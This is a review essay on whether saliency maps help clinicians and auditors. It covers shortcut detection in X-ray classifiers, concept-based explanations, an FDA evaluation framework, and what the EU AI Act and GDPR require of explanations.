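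The cited experiments tested explanations that language models gave in words, so they don't directly concern saliency maps. But Müller's review supports a similar conclusion for images, since several studies found that maps made people agree more with the model without making them more accurate.

Afroogh and colleagues cite the 9.1-point loss in Jabbour and colleagues' trial to show what happens when clinicians see a biased model with explanations. But the loss was larger, at 11.3 points, when clinicians saw the biased model without explanations. The trial shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from a biased model, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the harm.

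Explanations have also moved trust in the right direction in some cases. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* mentions two studies in which clinicians trusted a system less after it explained incorrect advice. The format of an explanation matters for language models too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which physicians relied on a language model more appropriately when it gave step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses instead.

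Ud Din and colleagues also found that, in the two studies where explanations made clinicians safer, the explanations had been designed specifically to discourage automatic agreement. One design showed clinicians contrasting explanations, so they had to weigh the alternatives before accepting an answer.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that adding a saliency map to a prediction doesn't reliably calibrate trust, which is more limited than the claim Afroogh and colleagues make. Some explanations may still calibrate trust for some tasks. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whose 2023 review Müller discusses, suggest that explanations help people make decisions only when they make the model's answer easier to verify. A map that points to a tiny fracture may do this, because a radiologist can look at the spot and see the break. But colouring a hazy patch the radiologist has already noticed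 doesn't help them check whether the haze is pneumonia or fluid.

Certification and explanation also serve different needs. A hospital can learn from a certificate that a model is right on 90 per cent of patients, but not whether it is right about the patient on the screen. Doctors would still want help judging that, although the model's confidence may be a better guide than a saliency map, as it was in Chapagai and colleagues' study.

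### Showing what as well as where

A saliency map shows where the evidence is in an image, but not how the model used it. If the map highlights a patch of lung, the classifier may have responded to the patch's density, shape or blurred edge. Similarly, a map can highlight the face in both fox photographs, but people who want to predict the model's answer need to know which feature of the face mattered.

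*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes a study in which radiologists used explanations of a model that determines how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions, but not the logic the model used to assign a stage.

Concept-based explanations try to name or illustrate what the model detected, which a saliency map leaves out. The simplest ones show other images in which the same part of the network responded strongly. Müller found six studies that compared saliency maps combined with concept-based explanations to saliency maps alone, and the combination helped people more in all six. Saliency maps alone have a less consistent record when compared with no explanation. However, six studies is a small number, and about half of the publications Müller reviewed were papers about a new technical method that added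 an experiment with people.

*ConEx* is a recent method of this kind. To represent a concept $k$ such as "yellow beak", it collects image segments that show yellow beaks and segments that show other concepts. It then averages the network's internal activations over each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_k = \mu_k^{+} - \mu_k^{-}$$

Regions of a new image whose activations match $v_k$ are where the network detects a yellow beak. ConEx covers those regions and measures the relative drop in the class probability:

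$$w_k = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \setminus k)}{p_c(x)}$$

Here $x \setminus k$ is the image with the concept covered. If covering the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.2, the beak's weight is 0.75. The reader learns that the model responded to a yellow beak, where the beak is, and how much it affected the prediction. The method covers regions in black, so the weight has the same weakness as a deletion test with black fill.

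In the ConEx paper's user study, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58 and 34 per cent for two earlier concept-based methods and 20 per cent expected from guessing. This shows that people can recognise the concepts, but the study didn't test whether the concepts help people predict the model's output. It also didn't include a plain saliency map for comparison.

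Ud Din and colleagues report that 46 clinicians at six hospitals evaluated a pregnancy ultrasound system and found its concept-based explanations useful in 72 per cent of cases. This figure again reflects opinion and does not measure how useful the explanations were.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, measured performance. Their models first predict concepts and then use only those concepts to make the final prediction. In one experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards. With an accurate model, players who saw the concepts chose the best move 91 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for players who saw only the advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81 and 78 per cent.

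Across both models the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only because Furby and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which assumes that concepts can't do harm. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Since explanations have done harm in many other experiments, the two-tailed test seems more appropriate.

A second experiment did the reverse and added saliency maps to concepts. Twelve clinicians with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin lesions with the help of a model that was right on seven of them. All twelve saw concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" and could change the concept values to see how the prediction responded. Half also saw saliency maps. The group with maps was right 81.7 per cent of the time and the group without them 75 per cent, a difference of four answers out of 60 that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09, again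 one-tailed).

Even with concepts, the clinicians did not always rely on the model appropriately. They agreed with its original prediction in 93 of 120 cases, although it was right in only 84, so they must have accepted at least 9 of its 36 errors. They agreed less often when they had changed a concept (66 per cent) than when they had not (82 per cent). Experimenting with the model may have made them more critical, but they chose when to use the controls and may have done so mostly when they already had doubts. A trial that randomly assigned the controls could separate these explanations, but it would need far more than twelve clinicians.

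## What an auditor can establish from a saliency map

An auditor wants to know whether a model relies on something it should not, such as the metal letter on the hospital's X-rays. If a saliency map highlights the letter, the auditor has reason to test whether the model relies on it. Dozens of maps that highlight only the lungs don't rule out such a shortcut, because it may be rare, impossible to show on a map, or absent from the examples the developer chose.

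### Shortcuts that maps helped to find

Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse called Hans, who seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other an older design called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were accurate, so their test results did not reveal a problem. For horse photographs, the deep network's saliency maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of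 the horse photographs had a source tag, and nobody had noticed that these tags were characteristic of horse photographs.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs, which greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

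DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found shortcuts in networks they trained in the same way as several published COVID-19 classifiers. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while those without it came from a collection of more than 112,000 images from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

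The first warning came from an accuracy test, in which the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps then suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and in other cases the image edges or the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a separate network to redraw X-rays without COVID-19 to resemble those with it, and vice versa. This network often added or removed the same letters, which supported the suspicion that the original networks relied on them, without using a saliency map.

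### Adding and removing the suspected cue

An auditor can find out whether a classifier uses a letter coloured in the saliency map by changing the letter, leaving the rest of the image alone, and running the classifier again. The colour alone doesn't prove that the classifier uses the letter, because the map may be unfaithful.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this test into a number, the spurious score:

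$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{class } c \text{ after adding the cue} \,\big|\, \text{another class before}\big)$$

Suppose an auditor pastes the letter onto 200 films that don't have it and that the classifier doesn't label as pneumonia. If the classifier now labels 180 of them as pneumonia, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues say that a model relies on a cue if the score is above 0.85, and treat a model as normal if the score is below 0.1 for every cue and class they test.

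The auditor also needs a control, because pasting anything onto a film might change the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a film with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. They measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19.

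| Film | Change in log odds after swapping markers | Random swaps with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| With COVID-19 | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Without COVID-19 | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the published p-values. A change of 13.85 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a network's output from one-to-a-million odds of COVID-19 to about even odds. The researchers also tested shoulder position, which differed between the two sources. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a film raised the log odds by 6.57.

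Adding the letter can show that it is sufficient for a prediction, and removing it can show that it is necessary. It is best to do both, because a cue can be one without being the other. An auditor should also record the class scores, because the spurious score does not count a letter that raises the probability of pneumonia from 10 to 45 per cent without changing the label.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

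In the horse and COVID-19 examples, researchers saw something odd on a map and recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the person reading the map doesn't know what to look for. They planted one of three cues in the training images: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. They used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on the cue.

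The table shows how closely the maps for images with a tag resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The measure is structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Task and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee, uses the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
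| Knee, ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to mark it when the model ignored it. For the gradient on dog breeds, the model that ignored the tag even came closer to the ideal map than the model that used it. Guided Backpropagation had the highest values for models that used the tag, but also for models that ignored it, probably because it traces edges and printed text has many of them. Structural similarity may exaggerate the problem, since two mostly blank maps resemble each other whatever they mark. Even so, an auditor who rejected every model whose map marked a tag would reject some sound ones.

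With every method, the researchers had more trouble showing that a model relied on the blurred background, even when they knew the blur was there.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on images without any cue, which may be the only images an auditor has. On hand X-rays, the similarity between their maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that auditors can't use the maps to detect an unknown cue. By their rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps from those three methods did differ between the two models. But an auditor rarely has a version of the model trained without the cue for comparison, and the maps of two such models trained separately might differ just as much.

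In a further experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. Among people who weren't warned about possible shortcuts, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the model with a shortcut a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only its predictions. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Warning people who saw the maps didn't lower their median rating. Only people who were warned and saw a concept-based explanation rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

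*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well methods do this. A good score would show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but an auditor would still have to notice that information and recognise what it meant.

Some shortcuts, such as the overall sharpness of an image, have no location for a map to mark. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) examined three classifiers on COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays. The classifiers did clearly worse on X-rays from elsewhere, and a clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps found that many highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy lung areas typical of the disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined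 the same collection without using maps. Its "detectives" are networks that each check for one possible shortcut. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectives found shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast. A classifier that used overall sharpness could produce a map that coloured the ribs, the lungs or anything else with edges, which would give a reader no reason to suspect sharpness. The detectives show only that a shortcut is available in the data, so the auditor must still blur or sharpen some X-rays to find out whether a particular classifier uses it.

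### Why a few good maps don't clear a model

Suppose a cue appears in a share $q$ of the images, and that when it appears, there is a chance $d$ that the map marks it and the auditor notices. The chance of finding nothing in $n$ randomly chosen maps is

$$(1 - qd)^n$$

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag ($q \approx 0.2$), so an auditor who never missed a tag ($d = 1$) would still have an 11 per cent chance of seeing none in 10 maps. If a cue is on 5 per cent of films, an auditor who always notices it needs 59 maps to bring the chance of seeing none below 5 per cent, and one who notices it half the time needs 119. If the cue is a blur that no map reveals, $d$ is zero and the auditor will not find it in any number of maps.

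Joseph Janizek, one of the COVID-19 researchers, similarly said that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many images. He was quoted in an article by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021).

People can also miss a pattern in a large number of maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which computes maps for a collection of images and groups similar ones, so that an auditor can inspect the groups instead of every map. They found that the older classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by a tag on upright photographs, by a tag on wide photographs, and by hurdles or other riding equipment.

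The analysis also showed that the deep network, which had seemed sound, relied on a shortcut. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. On aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Manual inspection of maps for all 20 classes had missed this. The researchers then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

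Grouping saliency maps makes an auditor more likely to notice a cue that the maps already mark, but it can't reveal one that they don't. The auditor still has to decide whether each group reflects a legitimate strategy. Hurdles, for example, are evidence that a horse is nearby, but they are a poor reason for a model to report a horse in an empty arena.

### Sensible maps of wrong predictions

Auditors also use maps to judge whether a model's individual predictions are sound. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) tested this use on VinDr-CXR, the two-hospital Hanoi collection that Chapagai and colleagues also used. They compared 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks with boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on. Even for correct predictions, at most 15 per cent of the map's score fell inside the boxes.

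When a network's finding was wrong, its map often still highlighted a region that was abnormal. The maps for these errors had 9.8 per cent more of their score on abnormal regions than the chance level the researchers calculated. A reviewer who saw real disease in the highlighted region could easily take it as confirmation that the network had named the right disease.

Missed findings showed a similar pattern. For one of the networks, a vision transformer, the researchers classed 51 per cent of the misses as "attentive" and the rest as "blind". The attentive misses included every enlarged heart that the network failed to report. This distinction could help a developer, because a network that responds to the right region but gives the wrong answer needs a different fix from one that ignores the region. But the distinction is only as reliable as the maps. The maps of one network, a DenseNet-121,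 narrowly failed the weight randomisation test, with a correlation of 0.51 between the maps before and after randomisation. Chapagai and colleagues had trained a network of the same design, and its Grad-CAM maps passed, with a correlation of 0.03 after they randomised only the last layer. A pass therefore doesn't show that another method, or another trained copy of the network, would also pass.

Zain and colleagues used a single collection, and their rule for choosing which class to explain excluded three important findings, including collapsed lung. They describe their audit as a warning signal that can complement ordinary error analysis.

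For some networks, the map isn't even a separate piece of evidence about the prediction. In Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network, the last step before the class score is an average over the feature grid. If $M(u,v)$ is the class activation map on a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, and $b$ is a constant that the network adds to the score $S$, then

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(S - b)$$

With a grid of 10 by 10 cells, a score of 3 and $b = 0$, the cells always add up to 300, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Grad-CAM shows the positive part of this map. An auditor who treats a high score and a bright map as separate evidence is therefore counting much of the same evidence twice.

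### Who chooses the map

A doctor sees whatever map the software displays. An auditor has the additional problem that the developer, who wants the model to pass, may have chosen how to make the map and which examples to show. In the two-feature pneumonia score, the lung patch and the metal letter both contribute, but their colours depend on these choices:

| Choice | Lung patch | Metal letter |
|---|---|---|
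| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, empty film as baseline | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, colouring only scores above 60% of the highest | 1 | no colour |
| Integrated Gradients, empty film with the letter as baseline | 1 | 0 |

All the numbers are correct, and a developer could defend each choice. For example, if the baseline is an empty film that includes the letter, the map shows what distinguishes this patient's film from an empty one at the same hospital. But an auditor who saw only the last two maps would have no reason to suspect the letter. With Grad-CAM, the developer also chooses which layer of the network to compute the map from.

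The choice of examples matters just as much. *CovidAID* (2020) presents a COVID-19 classifier and shows RISE maps for some X-rays of patients with the disease, as an additional check against overfitting and to see whether the model used the right features. A reader can't tell how typical these maps are, though nothing suggests that they were picked to make the model look good. Maps for patients without COVID-19 would also have been informative, because a model can also take a shortcut by relying on a marker that signals the absence of disease.

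A developer who wants to deceive an auditor can go further, since it is possible to make a model yield misleading maps.

### The argument from conflicting interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that an auditor shouldn't rely on explanations from a party with opposing interests. It contrasts this situation with cooperative ones, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. Its main example of conflict is a bank that refuses a loan and has to explain the decision to a customer who may challenge it.

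The argument is that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so many explanations are defensible. Whoever provides the explanation can influence it by choosing the method, the method's settings, the model, and the reference data. The auditor can rule out absurd choices but can't prove that one reasonable choice is more correct than another. To check whether an explanation is related to the model at all, the auditor must be able to run the model on chosen inputs. But with that access, the auditor can test the model's decisions directly, without relying on the explanation.

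Bordt and colleagues support the argument with experiments on tabular data. In one, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. In another, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. For a typical credit model, they found more than 100 different changes per applicant that would have reversed the decision.

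One reply, which Sarpong and Commey give to disagreement between methods in general, is that methods don't contradict each other if they answer different questions. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this reply and accept that the methods measure different things, but say that this is what gives the provider room to choose. The reply therefore works only if the auditor chooses the question.

They also concede that an auditor's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and insist only that the auditor should design and run them. That condition allows saliency maps that the auditor computes. Such maps are also less redundant for images than for loan applications, because an auditor can test each column of a loan application for discrimination, but nobody has a list of everything visible in an X-ray. The horse tags show how a map can suggest a test that the auditor wouldn't have thought of.

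It is less clear how far the argument applies to medicine. Bordt and colleagues treat medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree", and expect a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer to work closely with the doctors who use it. That seems right during development, but the company's interests differ from the auditor's when it later wants a hospital to buy the tool or has to answer for a missed cancer.

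### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs at least permission to run the model on images of their choice and see the class scores. With that, they can add and remove cues, and compute maps with RISE, LIME or simple masking. Gradients and Grad-CAM also require access to the network's internals. The training data would be valuable too, because an auditor could check whether tags, markers or scanner types correlate with particular diagnoses.

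Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down the class score to explain, the attribution method, the baseline, the layer and the colour scale, along with what would count as a problem. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the result depended on how the maps were compared. They had predicted in advance that, for the same finding, maps would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. When they pooled all findings, the convolutional network's maps showed no change at Stanford, but when they compared each finding separately, the maps were less concentrated for five of six. Someone free to choose the analysis afterwards could have reported either result. The auditor can still try alternatives, as long as they report those results as exploratory. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, recomputed some of their maps with baseline images from a different collection and found them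 similar.

The auditor should also draw cases at random, preferably in separate samples of correct reports, false alarms and missed findings, and of films from each hospital. In a pooled sample, many routine cases could hide a rare failure.

Someone else must be able to recompute the maps, which requires the model version, code, settings and random seeds. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review of 371 studies by Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, found that only 17.5 per cent shared their code. Of the 193 studies that validated their explanations, 104 relied on experts or users, and only 10 relied on quantitative measures alone.

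The audit also needs tests that don't depend on maps. Chapagai and colleagues found that their convolutional network detected 42 per cent of cases of fluid in the lungs at the training hospital but less than 1 per cent at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford films fairly well by how likely they were to show fluid, but the cut-off for reporting it was wrong for those films. Counting the missed cases revealed this fault, which a map would not have done. The researchers recommend using labelled local cases to adjust such cut-offs before trying to calibrate a check based on maps.

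Testing at another hospital isn't sufficient either, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, on films from new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier can use it as a shortcut and still pass the test.

### A framework from FDA researchers

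Lago and colleagues, the researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration who defined plausibility for pneumonia maps, released their proposal as a preprint in June 2025 and published a revised version in January 2026. It offers a common way to evaluate and report explanations in medical imaging, and puts four criteria in a fixed order:

| Order | Criterion | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
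| 1 | Consistency | Does the map stay similar when the image changes slightly? | add noise or rotate the image |
| 2 | Plausibility | Does the map match what experts mark? | measure overlap with a lesion |
| 3 | Fidelity (faithfulness) | Does the map reflect how the model works? | randomise weights or delete regions |
| 4 | Usefulness | Does the map help people do the task? | compare clinicians with and without it |

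Testing usefulness only after a method passes the first three criteria saves effort, because developers can check those three on existing images, while usefulness requires a study with medical professionals.

The results go on a scorecard with two parts. The descriptive part lists the method and software version, the intended readers, the task and the model. It also covers known limitations and failures, recommendations for use, and how the developers validated the method. The quantitative part gives the results for the four criteria. An auditor could ask for the descriptive part before receiving any maps, which would make it harder for a developer to change the method later.

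To demonstrate the framework, Lago and colleagues used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with one lesion. Because software had generated the images, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They could also vary the radiation dose, which would be unethical with real patients. Their detector had been trained on images of fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius, and for that breast type it perfectly separated images with lesions from images without them. They tested it on lesions of 5 mm radius to make the task harder.

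Researchers compared two relatives of Grad-CAM. Eigen CAM finds the main patterns in the network's feature maps, while Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on the output. When the researchers changed the dose or rotated the images, the maps fluctuated noticeably although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesions significantly better. It also had better fidelity, since masking its highest-scoring region made the detector less accurate, while masking Eigen CAM's left accuracy largely intact. The researchers did not evaluate whether either kind of map would be useful to a radiologist.

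One of their examples of fidelity is questionable. When masking the highest-scoring region of an image left the prediction unchanged but changed the map a lot, they took this as a sign of higher fidelity. But the unchanged prediction means the masked region wasn't necessary for it, and the large change in the map could just as well be a sign of inconsistency. They do say that testers should consider the model's accuracy together with the change in the map, and that accuracy can fall for several reasons.

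The order of the criteria suits clinicians, for whom Lago and colleagues designed the framework, better than it suits auditors. Their paper describes a classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image. A map that showed this would have high fidelity but low plausibility, so it would fail the plausibility test at the second step, before anyone had checked its fidelity. But an auditor needs to see this map. It makes more sense for an audit to test fidelity before plausibility, and to treat an implausible map that passes the fidelity test as a sign of a possible fault in the model.

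The framework sets no pass marks, so developers have to choose and justify their own thresholds for each application, task and type of image. The published research article includes a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the FDA's views or policy, so completing the scorecard doesn't in itself satisfy any FDA requirement.

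## What laws and safety rules ask of explanations

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor its data protection law, the GDPR, mentions saliency maps, but both require someone to explain a system's output to someone else. A company that sells maps with its classifier may hope that the maps will meet this requirement. Whether they can depends on who is owed the explanation, because the hospital that runs the chest X-ray classifier needs different information from a person who wants to contest a decision.

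### Which image classifiers count as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers any system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the safety laws in Annex I, if an outside body must assess that product before it is sold. The pneumonia classifier falls into this group because it is a medical device and EU law requires an outside assessment for most diagnostic software.

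The second way is through a list of uses. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that pick out people in a crowd by their faces, sort people by sensitive traits, read emotions, watch for cheating in exams, or recognise people at a border. It leaves out systems that only confirm someone is who they say they are.

Some classifiers may belong to both groups. Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so if a hospital used the X-ray classifier to decide whom to treat first, it might fall under that annex too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, specifies which assessment procedure applies to a system in both groups.

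The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has some influence over how the system is classified. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies. A provider can also argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, which probably include many classifiers that judge behaviour from video.

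### What the provider owes the hospital

Article 13 governs what the provider must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply complete, correct and clear instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that might change it. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

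A saliency map could be part of that ability, but Article 13 doesn't require one and sets no test for it. The requirement that instructions be correct still gives a hospital some protection. If the instructions describe the red areas as what the classifier relied on, but the maps stay the same when someone scrambles the network's weights, the instructions are wrong. If they describe the map only as tracing edges in the film, they are correct but hardly relevant to a doctor, and Article 13 requires relevance too.

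A sentence in the instructions can also be more useful than a map. If the provider knows that the classifier is less accurate at hospitals that use a different metal letter, it must say so, whatever the maps show. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 84 per cent" would also benefit from knowing whether about 84 of 100 patients with that output have pneumonia. The provider can find out by testing the classifier on labelled films, but a saliency map doesn't show it.

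### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override it. The text mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as one thing to take into account, which is the AI Act's closest reference to something like a saliency map.

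Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the law. A tool supplied to help doctors interpret the output may make the bias worse, as saliency maps did in some of the experiments on over-reliance. Article 14 doesn't require that people become better at catching wrong predictions. A provider might therefore try to comply by adding a warning to the screen, even though a doctor can read a warning and still follow a wrong prediction.

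The stronger argument for testing maps on people rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14. If a trial showed that doctors missed more of the classifier's errors when they saw its maps, the provider would struggle to argue that the maps supported effective oversight. But Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a trial.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A saliency map could undermine this safeguard, because two people who see the same highlighted scar on a face may well make the same mistake.

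### What the affected person can ask for

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page limits this right to decisions that the deployer based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and that have legal or similarly significant effects the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

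Article 86 limits the right to systems listed in Annex III, so it doesn't cover those that are high-risk only under product law (Annex I). A patient can't use it to ask why the pneumonia classifier produced its score, unless the hospital's use of the classifier also falls under Annex III, as emergency triage might. Article 86 also excludes one Annex III group, the safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic systems.

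Suppose a university uses a camera system that flags a student for cheating, and a lecturer cancels the student's exam. A saliency map might show that the system reacted to the student's left hand. The student would still not know whether the lecturer watched the recording, what the lecturer saw in it, or whether the flag alone was enough. Article 86 most directly concerns those facts, and the university can provide them without a map. If the lecturer simply accepted the flag, the university might need a map, because the main elements of the decision would then lie inside the classifier. Even then, the map might not show whether the student's hand was near a pocket or holding a phone, since both could produce the same red patch.

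### When the duties start

The 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most of the duties for high-risk systems, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

| Provision | System listed in Annex III | System covered only by product law |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | does not apply |

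White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III. The *Article 86* and *Article 13* pages on artificialintelligenceact.eu give the same dates as the table.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. A university could argue that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III before December 2027. The student could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that lawmakers could have postponed the right too if they had wanted to.

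Article 111(2), a transitional rule, creates a further problem for the student. Under this rule, the AI Act applies to systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start in December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from then on. Any Annex III system in use in 2026 was on the market before that date. Read literally, the rule would leave Article 86 with no systems to apply to until then. According to the amendment's introduction, the rule has a narrower purpose, to let companies keep selling existing models without new requirements or certification. A right to ask a university for its reasons does not interfere with that. A court may have to settle the question.

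If the right already applies, the deployer must explain decisions 16 months before Article 13 requires the provider to supply information that might help. For example, a university could explain how its lecturer used the flag but might know very little about what triggered the flag.

Under the transitional rule, a company that sells an X-ray classifier before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting Articles 13 and 14, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Hospital doctors could therefore use a classifier for years without either article applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

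The duties for medical devices could also become lighter. The amended Act lets the European Union limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, for products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply. Medical devices otherwise remain in the high-risk regime. Only AI in machinery was removed from that regime, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

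### Meaningful information under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, must provide it. The right mainly concerns decisions made without real human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it usually won't cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes with a classifier's help. The EU Court of Justice made this boundary less clear in 2023, when it ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A hospital whose doctors almost always followed the classifier could face a similar argument.

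In February 2025, the CJEU explained in case C-203/22 what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

According to the CJEU judgment, the company explained to the customer that the assessment had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. The information she received showed that she had very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the explanation did not match the facts. A saliency map poses the same danger when it highlights the lung but the classifier relies on the metal letter.

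The Court ruled that the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how. The word "actually" comes closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in Articles 13, 14 or 86 of the AI Act. An explanation that describes a different procedure would not meet this requirement, even if it persuades the person.

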